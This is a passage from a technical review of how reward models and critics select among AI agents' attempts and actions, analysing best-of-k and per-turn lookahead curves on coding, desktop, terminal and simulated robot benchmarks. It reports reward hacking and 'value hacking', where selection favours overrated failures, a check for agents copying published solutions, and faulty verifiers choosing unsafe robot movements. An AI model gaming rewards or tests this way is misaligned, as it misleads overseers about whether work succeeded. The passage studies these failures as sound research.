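This time the success rate rose without a visible plateau in all four cases, including those with ordinary attempts. At k = 5, selection among ordinary attempts achieved half of the possible gain for both agents, even though the critic had never trained on attempts by GPT-4o.

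The two studies together suggest that a better-trained critic gives high scores to fewer failed attempts, so its best-of-k curve keeps rising to larger values of k. The 2025 critic learned from 80,000 attempts at 6,500 tasks, while the 2024 critic's tasks came mainly from a set of 3,300. The researchers also retrained the policy and changed the critic's training target, so the studies can't show which change was responsible.

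The new training target probably mattered less for selection than the other changes. The 2024 critic was trained to predict a final reward of 0 or 20 plus small rewards for each turn, which GPT-4o assigned by looking for clearly poor actions. The 2025 critic was trained only on the final result, using TD(λ). But selection depends on the value of an attempt's last action, and both critics use the final result as the target for that action.

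The increase in training data may also be smaller than the difference between the totals. Pan and colleagues report that the 2024 project collected 80,036 trajectories, so the group apparently had most of the data already and trained its critic on part of it. The settings for the 2025 critic list 459 training steps of 128 sequences each, spread over four passes, or about 14,700 sequences per pass. Either several trajectories shared a sequence, or this critic also trained on only part of the collection.

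The shape of the best-of-k curve improved between the studies, but the 2025 system did not solve more tasks. With ten guided attempts, it reached 44.1% on its 50 tasks, compared with 48% in 2024. This comparison is imperfect because the 2024 group had repaired some of the test environments for its 50 tasks, which raised its score. On the full benchmark of 500 tasks, the two systems solved 40.8% and 40.6%, although the newer one made 15 attempts at each task and considered eight actions at every turn.

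With only 50 tasks, the curve's shape is uncertain. If going from five candidates to ten changes the outcome on six tasks, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net result has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 tasks (5 points). Chance could therefore explain both a dip of one or two tasks in 2024 and the absence of a similar dip in 2025. Zainullina and colleagues report standard errors below 0.1 points for these selection results, which are far too small to include this uncertainty. They probably reflect only repeated draws from the same pool of attempts.

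A 2025 finding also fits poorly with the 2024 explanation. Guided search raised the critic's average score for failed attempts, whereas we would expect that average to fall if the search mainly removed overrated failures.

### Early plateaus in SWE-Gym

Pan and colleagues measured their main curve on all 500 tasks, so a single task matters much less. Their agent was weak by current standards and solved 20.6% of the tasks in one attempt. When the reward model chose among k attempts, the agent solved 29.8% at k = 8 and 32.0% at k = 16, while Pass@16 was 42.8%. The reward model achieved about half of the possible gain at k = 16, and each doubling of k added a roughly similar amount. The k = 1 result is not quite comparable with the rest of the curve, because the agent always took its most likely action in the first attempt and sampled its actions in the others.

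The best version of the reward model used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Training all the weights on the same data lowered Best@8 from 29.8% to 27.2%. Pan and colleagues suggest that LoRA limits overfitting, but the LoRA version also made at most two passes through the data, compared with up to five for full training.

Training only on off-policy attempts led to a plateau near 22%, barely above the 20.6% of a single attempt. The extra attempts therefore added almost nothing, even though many of them were correct.

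The size of the reward model also affected how long results kept improving as k increased. In a separate experiment, agents using the MoatlessTools scaffold attempted the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, success rates stopped improving after k = 4 for both the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter agents. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, they were still improving at k = 8, where the larger agent's success rate had risen from 19.7% to 26.3%.

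These plateaus came too early for the experiments to show what would have followed. In the minimal model, a curve is almost flat around its peak, so a plateau between four and eight attempts could be the top of a curve that later falls. It could also be permanent, as happens when high-scoring errors affect only some of the tasks.

### Four reward models and three agents

The appendix to *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* compares four reward models on the three SWE-Hero agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Two of the reward models come from SWE-Lego, one from SWE-Gym and one from R2E-Gym.

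| Best-of-32 selector | SWE-Hero-7B | SWE-Hero-14B | SWE-Hero-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pass@1) | 50.0% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| SWE-Gym, 32B | 52.9% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| R2E-Gym | 55.9% | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| SWE-Lego, 8B | 57.9% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SWE-Lego, 30B | 57.9% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Perfect selector (Pass@32) | 76.0% | 78.4% | 79.8% |

All twelve combinations did better than a single attempt, but even the best selector achieved only 30% of the possible gain for the smallest agent, 25% for the middle one and 23% for the largest.

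No reward model was best for every agent. The SWE-Lego models led by two points or more with the 7B agent but came last with the 14B agent. With the 32B agent, all four reward models were within 0.8 points (four tasks) of one another. A ranking of reward models based on one agent may therefore not hold for another.

The gains also depend on which single-attempt score is the baseline. The table uses the average of all 32 attempts, which is the right baseline because the reward model chose from those same attempts. In their main results, Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA, who trained the agents, averaged three runs and obtained 52.7%, 60.8% and 62.2%, which is 2.1 to 3.4 points higher. Against those scores, the SWE-Gym model adds almost nothing for the 7B agent, and the smaller SWE-Lego model does slightly worse than a single attempt for the 14B agent. The difference between the two evaluations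 of the same agent was almost as large as many of the gains from selection.

Most of these figures cover only k = 32. The exception is the 8-billion-parameter SWE-Lego model, which has full curves. Its success rate rose with k for all three agents, but the gap to Pass@k also widened, reaching as much as 15 points at k = 16 and 18 points at k = 32. This gap can widen without the reward model choosing worse, because Pass@k rises whenever any attempt succeeds on a new task, even by luck, while Best@k rises only if the reward model also selects that attempt.

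### A flat curve and a rising one on desktop tasks

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu et al., 2025) compared two ways of selecting among an agent's attempts at 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. Both used general vision-language models, which can read screenshots as well as text, rather than a reward model trained for the purpose. The agent ran on GPT-5 Mini and succeeded in 49.8% of single attempts.

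WebJudge scores each attempt separately from 1 to 5 and picks the highest-scoring one. This helped slightly at around four attempts, but the success rate then levelled off and fell to 50.4% at around ten, which is only two more tasks than an average run solves. The other judge, BJudge, describes what each action changed on the screen and then compares all the descriptions in a single prompt. Its success rate kept rising and reached 60.2% with ten attempts.

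Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that a judge has to compare attempts with each other for selection to work at larger k. Their experiments only partly support this, because BJudge also had better input than WebJudge. BJudge reached 56.0% when it compared plain screenshots instead of descriptions, so comparison may explain more than half of its lead over WebJudge.

Ties may also have flattened the curve. WebJudge has only five possible scores, and the researchers broke ties at random. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a judge restricted to whole-number scores tied on 27% of pairs of coding attempts. When many attempts tie for the top score, Best@k settles at the share of those attempts that succeeded. Finer scores might have helped WebJudge even without comparing attempts with each other.

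Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also examined BJudge's mistakes, using ten attempts per task by an agent running on GPT-5. On the 159 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, BJudge's pick passed the benchmark's scripts 78.4% of the time. The researchers then reviewed the 35 tasks on which BJudge had apparently chosen wrongly and found only 12 real mistakes. In the rest, the scripts had rejected correct work. This raised the accuracy to 92.8%, but a review limited to apparent mistakes can only raise the figure, because it doesn't check for failed attempts that the scripts wrongly accepted.

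Eight of the 12 mistakes came from errors in the descriptions, such as a missed minus sign. In the other four, the agent, which could either write code or operate the screen, made the right change with code and then overwrote it by clicking. These attempts produced long, detailed descriptions, and BJudge preferred them to successful attempts in which the code had done everything in one step. This error systematically gives failed attempts high scores, and it can occur even when an attempt isn't unusual.

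Mixing in a weaker agent produced another kind of loss. With four attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the selected attempt succeeded on 69.9% of tasks and Pass@4 was 74.5%. Replacing two of those attempts with attempts by GPT-5 Mini raised Pass@4 to 75.6% but lowered the selected result to 66.0%. GPT-5 Mini solved a few additional tasks, but it also supplied more failures for BJudge to choose by mistake. Pairing Opus with the stronger GPT-5 instead raised the selected result to 71.6% and Pass@4 to 79.1%.

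### Small gains for stronger agents

More recent agents solve most benchmark tasks on the first attempt, which leaves less room for selection to improve results. Kwok and colleagues tested such agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model, as the selector. It reads two attempts at a time and scores each on a 20-level scale. Each score is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, which avoids ties. A tournament of these comparisons decides the winner.

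| Agent and benchmark | k | Single attempt | Selected attempt | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| Three different models on SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on MedAgentBench (medical records) | 5 | 70.2% | 73.3% | not given |

Selection achieved 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified, but the absolute improvements were small. The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with a set of 89 tasks, which would make the gain there about three tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the candidates were one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Opus, the best of the three, scored 76.8% alone, and selection added only 1.4 points.

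*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces Scout, a 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on annotated failures, mostly from command-line tasks. Selecting among attempts by frontier agents, Scout reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the much larger general models that chose from the same attempts, reached 84.3% and 75.8%. Single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 81.8% and 75.6% of the tasks. Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was much larger on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark closest to Scout's training data.

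These results are each for a single small k, so we can't tell from them whether the curve was still rising. Developers also use few attempts when they apply the method to new models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model that uses Kwok and colleagues' procedure to choose among its own five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task.

### How often the curves rose, levelled off or fell

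*SWE-Master* (2026) used a model that simulates test runs to select among attempts on SWE-bench Verified, and the success rate rose consistently with the number of attempts for two versions of an agent. *SWE-World* compared three selectors on one shared set of attempts, also on SWE-bench Verified. Results kept improving up to k = 8 with one selector, levelled off at about k = 5 with another, and fluctuated from k = 3 with the third.

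The counts in the table cover every curve whose shape the researchers describe. Each curve shows one selector applied to one source of attempts. "Flat" includes curves that rose briefly before levelling off and the one that fluctuated.

| Study | Tasks | Largest k | Rising | Flat | Falling or uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 50 | about 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zainullina and colleagues | 50 | 5 for GPT-4o, at least 10 for Qwen | 4 | 0 | 0 |
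| Pan and colleagues, OpenHands | 500 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pan and colleagues, MoatlessTools | 300 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shum and colleagues | 500 | 32 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *SWE-World* | 500 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *SWE-Master* | 500 | not stated | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* | 500 | 32 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 361 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 16 | 6 | 3 |

Rising curves are by far the most common, but the count probably makes selection look more reliable than it is. Researchers who introduce a selector have more reason to publish it if its curve rises. Three of the six flat curves come from older selectors used as baselines for new ones, often with agents or tasks they were not designed for. The 25 curves are also far from independent, since several share a reward model, a pool of attempts or a research team.

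Two of the three falling or uneven curves come from Shum and colleagues' reward models trained on 500 and 2,000 examples. The third comes from Nebius' critic, which was trained on about 21,000. Pan and colleagues' main reward model had fewer training examples than that, but its curve rose. If the dip Nebius observed was real, a small training set is not the only possible cause of a fall.

### The smallest fall these experiments could detect

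Whether an experiment can detect a fall in a best-of-k curve depends on the number of tasks and on the largest k. Suppose that increasing k changes the outcome on 10% of the tasks. If gains and losses are equally likely, a net loss must exceed about two standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance. That is 9 percentage points with 50 tasks, 7 with 89, between 3 and 4 with 300 to 361, and 3 with 500. Averaging over many random subsets makes the results for smaller k less noisy, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower.

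By this standard, neither Nebius study could have detected a moderate fall, and the slight drop in WebJudge's curve is too small to mean much. Experiments with 500 tasks could detect a fall of three points, but only if it happened within the range of k they tested.

The minimal model illustrates what that range can leave out. This example reuses the mixed benchmark of easy (p = 0.55) and hard (p = 0.05) tasks, with two different rates of high-scoring errors.

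| k | Error rate 2% | Error rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 64% |
| 16 | 57% | 72% |
| 32 | 47% | 77% |
| 64 | 27% | 71% |

At an error rate of 2%, the curve levels off by k = 16 and has clearly fallen by k = 32. At 0.5%, or one high-scoring error in every 200 attempts, the curve is still rising at k = 32 and falls only later. A curve that rises up to k = 8 or 16 is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to use with more attempts.

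Best@k starts to fall after fewer attempts when the agent is strong, but the fall may be too small to measure. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task and 2% of its attempts are high-scoring errors, Best@k peaks at 93.5% with three attempts and drops to 90.4% with five. That is a loss of about three tasks on an 89-task benchmark. Five attempts would still beat a single attempt by ten points, so a study that reported only those two results would show an improvement, but not that three attempts do better with less compute.

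## Selecting an action at every turn

A scaffold can also use a reward model to choose actions during an attempt. In one-step lookahead, the policy proposes K actions at each turn, the reward model scores them, and the scaffold executes the one with the highest score. It discards the others, and the next turn starts from the resulting state. The guided search in the two Nebius studies works this way.

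Lookahead suits coding agents because they usually work in Docker containers, isolated environments with their own files and running programs. Zainullina and colleagues explain that existing tools can't reliably save and restore a container partway through an attempt. A search that tries an action, looks at the result and goes back is therefore impractical. Lookahead executes only one action per turn, so it never has to go back. But the reward model has to score each action before anyone knows its result.

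With a perfect reward model, lookahead could never do worse on average than the policy alone. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, derive the change in expected reward J for an imperfect one:

J(π_K) − J(π) = E[ g(s) − ε(s) ] / (1 − γ).

Here π is the policy alone, π_K is the policy with selection, and γ is the discount for later rewards. The sampling gain g(s) is how much better the best of the K proposals is than an average one. The selection error ε(s) is how much worse the selected action is than the best of the K. Selection helps if the average error is smaller than the average gain. Both averages are over the situations the agent reaches with selection, so a reward model that works well on attempts made without selection can still fail in situations its own choices lead to.

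### How selection pressure builds up

Best-of-k selection makes one choice per task, while lookahead makes one per turn. With K = 4 and 30 turns, the policy proposes 120 actions, as many as in four complete attempts of the same length, but the selection can be far stronger. By the KL divergence formula given earlier, one choice among four candidates moves the distribution by at most ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. These divergences add up over turns, so 30 turns can reach about 19. Best-of-k selection would need about 530 million complete attempts to move the distribution that far.

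Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, make the similar point that when text is generated in blocks, choosing the best block each time in effect scores exponentially many complete texts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains why choosing among complete texts is so much weaker. When the reward is a sum over many parts, the totals of long texts cluster around the average, so finding one far above it takes exponentially many samples.

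Stronger selection finds more good actions, but also more actions that the reward model overrates. The minimal model of high-scoring errors can illustrate both effects. Suppose 95% of proposed actions are good, 0.2% are bad actions that the reward model scores above every good one, and the remaining 4.8% are bad actions that it scores below every good one. Suppose also that a single bad action ruins the attempt.

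| K | Good action selected at one turn | Good actions at all 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 78.6% |
| 8 | 98.4% | 61.8% |
| 16 | 96.8% | 38.3% |
| 32 | 93.8% | 14.6% |

The number of turns doesn't affect which K is best, but choosing too large a K lowers the chance of success much more when there are many turns. Raising K from 2 to 16 lowers the chance of a good choice at a single turn by less than 3 percentage points, but it lowers the chance of a successful attempt by 44.

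The model is too pessimistic about agents that can repair a bad action, as real agents often can, but too optimistic in keeping the error rate constant when each choice changes the situations that follow. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this second effect in simulated robots. Their planner considered 256 short sequences of actions at every step and favoured those that a trained reward model scored highest. In all but one of the settings where harder search worsened performance, the reward model ranked candidates less accurately in the situations the search reached than in those the original policy reached.

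### Lookahead with a trained critic

Zainullina and colleagues tested lookahead with four candidates per turn on their 50 coding tasks. The figures given earlier come from runs in which the agent could restart if it ended without submitting. The table shows the results without restarts.

| | Qwen-based agent | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| One attempt with lookahead | 26.8% | 27.2% |
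| Best of 5 ordinary attempts | 27.2% | 34.0% |
| Best of 5 attempts with lookahead | 36.5% | 40.0% |

For the Qwen-based agent, one attempt with lookahead did about as well as the best of five ordinary attempts and needed only one container. Lookahead also let the agent solve tasks that it had consistently failed. With lookahead, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded on 60% of the tasks, compared with 44% without it.

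A smaller critic, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, still helped the Qwen-based agent, which solved 21.0% of the tasks. With a 72-billion-parameter critic based on Qwen2.5, the agent solved only 22.8%, but the researchers had tuned the training settings for the Llama critic.

Success rates rose with K at first but stopped improving at K = 8. Zainullina and colleagues attribute this to the critic's limited ability to tell good actions from bad ones. Another possible reason is that the policy runs out of useful new proposals.

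Lookahead also raised the critic's average score for failed attempts. Zainullina and colleagues call this value hacking, meaning that the search finds actions whose value the critic overestimates. They saw some of it with GPT-4o too, and suggest retraining the critic on the attempts the search produces.

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so overestimation is likely, but the rise in the average doesn't prove it. A prediction of 0.4 partway through a failed attempt may be accurate, since 60% of attempts with that score should fail. Failed attempts with lookahead may also have come closer to a solution than ordinary failures. A better test would group the attempts with lookahead by predicted value and compare each group's prediction with its success rate.

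The selection results provide an indirect test for value hacking. If lookahead produced many failures that the critic scored highly, the same critic should be worse at choosing among complete attempts. With five ordinary attempts and restarts allowed, the critic achieved half of the possible gain, as reported earlier. With lookahead, that share fell to 40% for the Qwen-based agent, which is consistent with value hacking, but rose to 57% for GPT-4o, which is not. Fifty tasks are too few to determine whether value hacking occurred.

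Despite the overestimation, whatever its extent, lookahead raised the success rate by 10.6 points for the Qwen-based agent and 5.2 for GPT-4o. The selection error in the equation was therefore smaller than the sampling gain at K = 4, and the plateau suggests that the two were growing at about the same rate by K = 8.

### Robots with deliberately faulty verifiers

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, tested values of K up to 75 and controlled the errors themselves. Their policy, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. Each time, the policy proposed K short movements, a verifier chose one, and the arm carried it out for five steps before the next choice. An episode could include 40 choices.

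The verifier was a physics simulator instead of a trained reward model. It predicted the result of each movement and gave equal weight to progress and safety, such as not touching a person's hand. The researchers added one of three errors to these predictions:

- **Position noise** shifted the predicted positions of objects at random, with a standard deviation of 10 cm along each axis.
- **Under-responsive dynamics** made the simulated arm react too weakly to commands.
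- **Over-responsive dynamics** made it react too strongly.

The next table covers all 60 cases in the study, with ten episodes per case. Safe completion means the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule, and a violation means it broke at least one.

| Selection | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None (K = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| K = 75, position noise | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| K = 75, under-responsive | 48.7% | 7.8% |
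| K = 75, over-responsive | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| K = 75, all three errors pooled | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| K = 75, no error | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Overall, selection with a faulty verifier still helped a little. It improved safe completion about half as much as selection with an error-free verifier, but reduced violations only about a fifth as much.

Khattar and colleagues also present groups and single tasks in which more candidates made things worse. They chose these after seeing the results, so the examples show that large declines can happen but not how often they do.

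| Selected example | Verifier error | K | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety, level 2 | Over-responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, level 0 | Over-responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana | Under-responsive | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

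Each figure in the first two rows is based on 50 episodes, and each figure in the last two is based on ten. The fall from 82% to 70% is a difference of six episodes, which could be due to chance. With 18 episodes per case instead of ten, safe completion in the human-safety group fell from 77% to 64%. If those 18 include the original ten, the rate in the new episodes alone fell from about 70% to 58%, which makes a real decline more likely. The decline in the obstacle-avoidance group was weaker in the larger sample.

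The human-safety example is also an unclear case of reward hacking, which Khattar and colleagues define as a growing gap between predicted and true reward without a matching improvement in behaviour, because the average predicted reward in this group fell between K = 30 and K = 75. Obstacle avoidance with position noise fits the definition better. Over the same range, predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while true reward fell from 0.023 to 0.022 and safe completion fell from 32% to 20%.

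An analysis of 40 cases not selected for showing declines provides better evidence. The researchers took saved decisions from episodes with position noise and let the verifier choose only among movements it predicted to be safe. It chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. Part of this increase arises because the count excludes 268 decisions in which the verifier predicted that none of the five candidates was safe. But such choices also increased under the other two types of error, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. Filtering out movements that the verifier predicts to be unsafe can't prevent it from choosing unsafe movements that it predicts to be safe.

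These errors are artificial, but Bakshi and Bose found larger losses with trained reward models. In their simplest test, the robot had to open a drawer, and the candidates were slightly altered copies of the policy's proposed action. A single altered action at each step earned 755 points per episode, while choosing the best of 16 with a reward model trained on 500 comparisons earned 530. On a second task, selection already did harm at K = 4. With 2,000 training comparisons, selection beat a single altered action at every K tested.

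### General language models on terminal tasks

Bhandari and colleagues replaced the trained critic with general language models. Two policies, K2-Horizon and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times. At every turn, either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash selected an action from a list of four or eight proposals. The selector saw the full history, but the list did not include the policy's reasoning.

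| Policy | Selector | No selection | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | Kimi-K3 | 73.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Kimi-K3 | 47.5% | 53.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 47.5% | 52.5% | 52.2% |

Bhandari and colleagues summarise the gains as 5–10%, and the table shows gains of about 3 to 11 percentage points. Doubling the number of candidates from four to eight clearly helped in only one of the four combinations. The other three declined by at most six attempts out of 356. More attempts ran out of time with eight candidates, which may partly explain the declines.

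K2-Horizon improved because it ran out of context or stopped with an error less often, though it submitted wrong solutions about as often as before. Qwen3.6-35B improved because it submitted fewer wrong solutions. Both policies needed 40–50% fewer turns, partly because the selectors favoured actions that combined several commands and rejected ones that only inspected files. Total generated tokens still rose by a factor of 3.6 to 8.7.

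A preference for visible progress can also lead a selector to give wrong actions high scores. In one task, the agent had to merge data from three files and label the values source_a, source_b and source_c. Five of the eight proposals wrote a script with the right labels but didn't run it. Kimi-K3 picked a proposal with the labels a, b and c because that proposal also ran its script. The agent later checked the output against its own wrong labels, and Kimi-K3 approved the submission. Without selection, the agent had solved this task in all four attempts.

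Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether selection encouraged cheating. A language model judge examined all 2,300 passing attempts and classified 17 as reward hacking, such as copying a published solution. The rate was 0.7% with selection and 0.9% without. In one of the 17, the selector had chosen the steps that led to the benchmark's reference solution.

This is good evidence that cheating did not produce the gains, but it is little help in estimating how often the selectors overrated bad actions. The check covered only attempts that passed the tests, and an overrated bad action, like the one in the data-merging task, usually leads to a failed attempt.

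### Why the results differ

The number of candidates explains part of the contrast between robots and terminal agents. At K = 8 and about 34 turns, selection in the terminal experiments could move the distribution by a KL divergence of up to 41. The robot experiments could reach 133 at K = 75, and would reach 41 with six or seven candidates. The comparison is rough because the actions are so different, but it suggests that the terminal experiments applied less selection pressure than the robot experiments with the steepest declines. The number of candidates can't explain everything, though, because Bakshi and Bose's weaker reward model already did harm at K = 4 on one task.

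*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the selector itself, because it kept the policy and the tasks the same. The policy, a 9-billion-parameter model for terminal tasks called TMAX-9B, succeeded in 50.0% of attempts without selection.

| Selector | Method | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B | Picks from a list | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B | Compares pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
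| TMAX-9B, trained as a selector | Compares pairs | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Picks from a list | 64.6% | 68.0% |

The selector's ability mattered most. When both picked from eight proposed actions, GPT-5.6 Sol did 17 points better than TMAX-9B. The policy was therefore proposing useful actions that the weaker selector failed to select. This supports Zainullina and colleagues' explanation that their critic caused the plateau at K = 8, rather than a shortage of good proposals.

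Both selectors used by Bhandari and colleagues are stronger agents than the policies they guided, with public scores of roughly 90% on the same benchmark. Some of the gain may therefore come from the selectors' better knowledge of how to solve the task.

Comparing actions with each other helped less consistently. For TMAX-9B, scoring each action separately worked slightly better than picking one from a list, even though the list allows direct comparison. Comparing two actions at a time added almost 4 points over the list at K = 8, but required 28 comparisons per turn. Comparison therefore seems to help when each decision is simple enough for the selector.

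Training had a smaller effect in this experiment. Kang and colleagues trained TMAX-9B on 117,000 comparisons made by GPT-5.6 Sol. This raised the success rate at K = 8 by 2.4 points, or about seven more successes in 294 attempts. On separate tasks, the selector made the same top choice as GPT-5.6 Sol 58% of the time after training, up from 39%. Most of the remaining clear mistakes were about what a command would do or whether it could run.

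Zainullina and colleagues' critic gave a larger gain, 10.6 points at K = 4, but it was a much larger model and was trained on the outcomes of real attempts instead of another model's judgements. The two studies also used different policies and benchmarks, so comparing them can't show which kind of training is better. Training doesn't guarantee a gain, as the robot reward model trained on only 500 comparisons shows.

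The tasks also differ in whether the agent can recover from a bad choice. In one terminal task, a selector chose an action that tested a web server's configuration. The test failed and exposed a mistake from the previous turn, which the agent then fixed. In the robot experiments, a single contact with a person's hand makes the whole episode unsafe, however well the robot acts afterwards.

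## Training reward models to make fewer high-scoring errors

Larger and more varied training sets tend to improve selection, but they still leave high-scoring errors. Researchers have therefore also changed how they choose training examples, what the reward model generates before scoring, and what it learns to predict.

### Retraining on the attempts that selection picks

In the minimal model with p = 0.30 and q = 0.02, high-scoring errors make up 2% of all attempts but 27.6% of those selected at k = 16. Developers can run tests on the selected attempts, add the failures to the training data with the correct label, and retrain the reward model. They repeat the process because the new reward model will have errors of its own. In Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, Yangel and Polezhaev (2025) recommend this loop as one remedy but say it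 takes a lot of computation and time.

Generating attempts takes most of the resources. In the example above, finding one high-scoring error takes about 58 attempts and about four test runs with best-of-k selection, compared with 50 of each with random sampling. Best-of-k selection finds no new kinds of failure because every attempt comes from the same policy. Lookahead can find new kinds because its choices lead the agent into situations that the policy alone rarely reaches.

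Coding attempts are slow to produce. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 2,308 seconds per attempt while training a coding agent. At that speed, 10,000 new attempts take about 6,400 hours of total running time, which can be split across machines.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, ran a related loop in Alfworld, the text environment of household chores. In each round, the current policy made 10,000 attempts. A reward model then learned to predict the value of each action, defined as the average final reward of the attempts that took that action in the same situation. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to choose actions with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. The next round's attempts came from the new policy, so they included any bad actions it had learned to take because the reward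 model scored them highly.

The policy and the reward model were both 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The table shows success rates in 134 games of a kind not used in training, with and without lookahead over 16 actions per turn.

| Policy | Source of the reward model's training attempts | Policy alone | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original policy | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | Original policy | 73.9% | 84.3% |
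| After round 2 | Round 1 policy | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | Round 2 policy | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The loop clearly improved the policy, but the table can't show whether retraining reduced high-scoring errors, because it never compares an older and a newer reward model on the same policy. Lookahead added only four games in three of the four cases. The large gain after round 1 came from a reward model that Choudhury had not yet retrained.

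The training runs provide more direct evidence. In every round, the success rate rose and then levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the reward model outside its training data. Retraining the reward model let the success rate rise again. When one run continued past 400 steps with the same reward model, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the predicted reward kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose, so comparing them did not expose the problem.

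Other projects make retraining the judge a routine step. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a repeating cycle for search agents that trains a task generator, then the reward model, then the policy. *VeriFine* (2026) describes a loop for robot-control models in which each policy's failures guide the choice of new training data. Each new policy starts from the same base model and has the same training budget, which makes it easier to tell whether better supervision caused an improvement.

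### Reasoning before the verdict

The critics in the earlier Nebius studies read each trajectory once and output a number, even in subtle cases. Yangel and Polezhaev instead trained critics to write out their reasoning before answering GOOD or BAD. The starting point was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model already trained to reason.

Prompting alone did not stop the model from approving too many failures, even with instructions to be very strict and to answer BAD whenever it had a reason for doubt. The model had high recall, meaning that it approved most successful attempts, but low precision.

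Yangel and Polezhaev then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model judged each training attempt eight times and received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. Training increased the probability of judgments whose reward was above the average for their group of eight.

In the first run, the model soon answered BAD every time, even when its own reasoning supported the opposite verdict. This answer was usually correct because most of the training attempts were failures. It was hard to unlearn because eight identical verdicts on the same attempt earn identical rewards, which gives the model nothing to learn from. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures stopped the model from always answering BAD, but the resulting critic had about the same precision and recall as the prompted model.

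To raise precision, Yangel and Polezhaev changed the rewards to penalise approving a failure more than rejecting a success. The last column, which follows from the rewards, gives the chance of success above which GOOD is the better answer.

| Critic | Success, GOOD | Failure, BAD | Failure, GOOD | Success, BAD | GOOD pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Precision | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 65% |
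| More precision | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 80% |

For example, suppose an attempt has probability x of being a success. Under the "more precision" rewards, GOOD earns 0.5x − (1 − x) on average and BAD earns 1 − x. The two are equal at x = 0.8.

The critic judged each attempt ten times to avoid ties, and the score was the share of GOOD verdicts. Selection improved with more judgments, up to about 20. The reasoning averaged 600 tokens, far fewer than a typical trajectory, and Yangel and Polezhaev consider the compute required comparable to that of the older critic. For ten judgments, this is true only if the software processes the trajectory once and reuses the result.

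### A correct patch that the strict critic rejected

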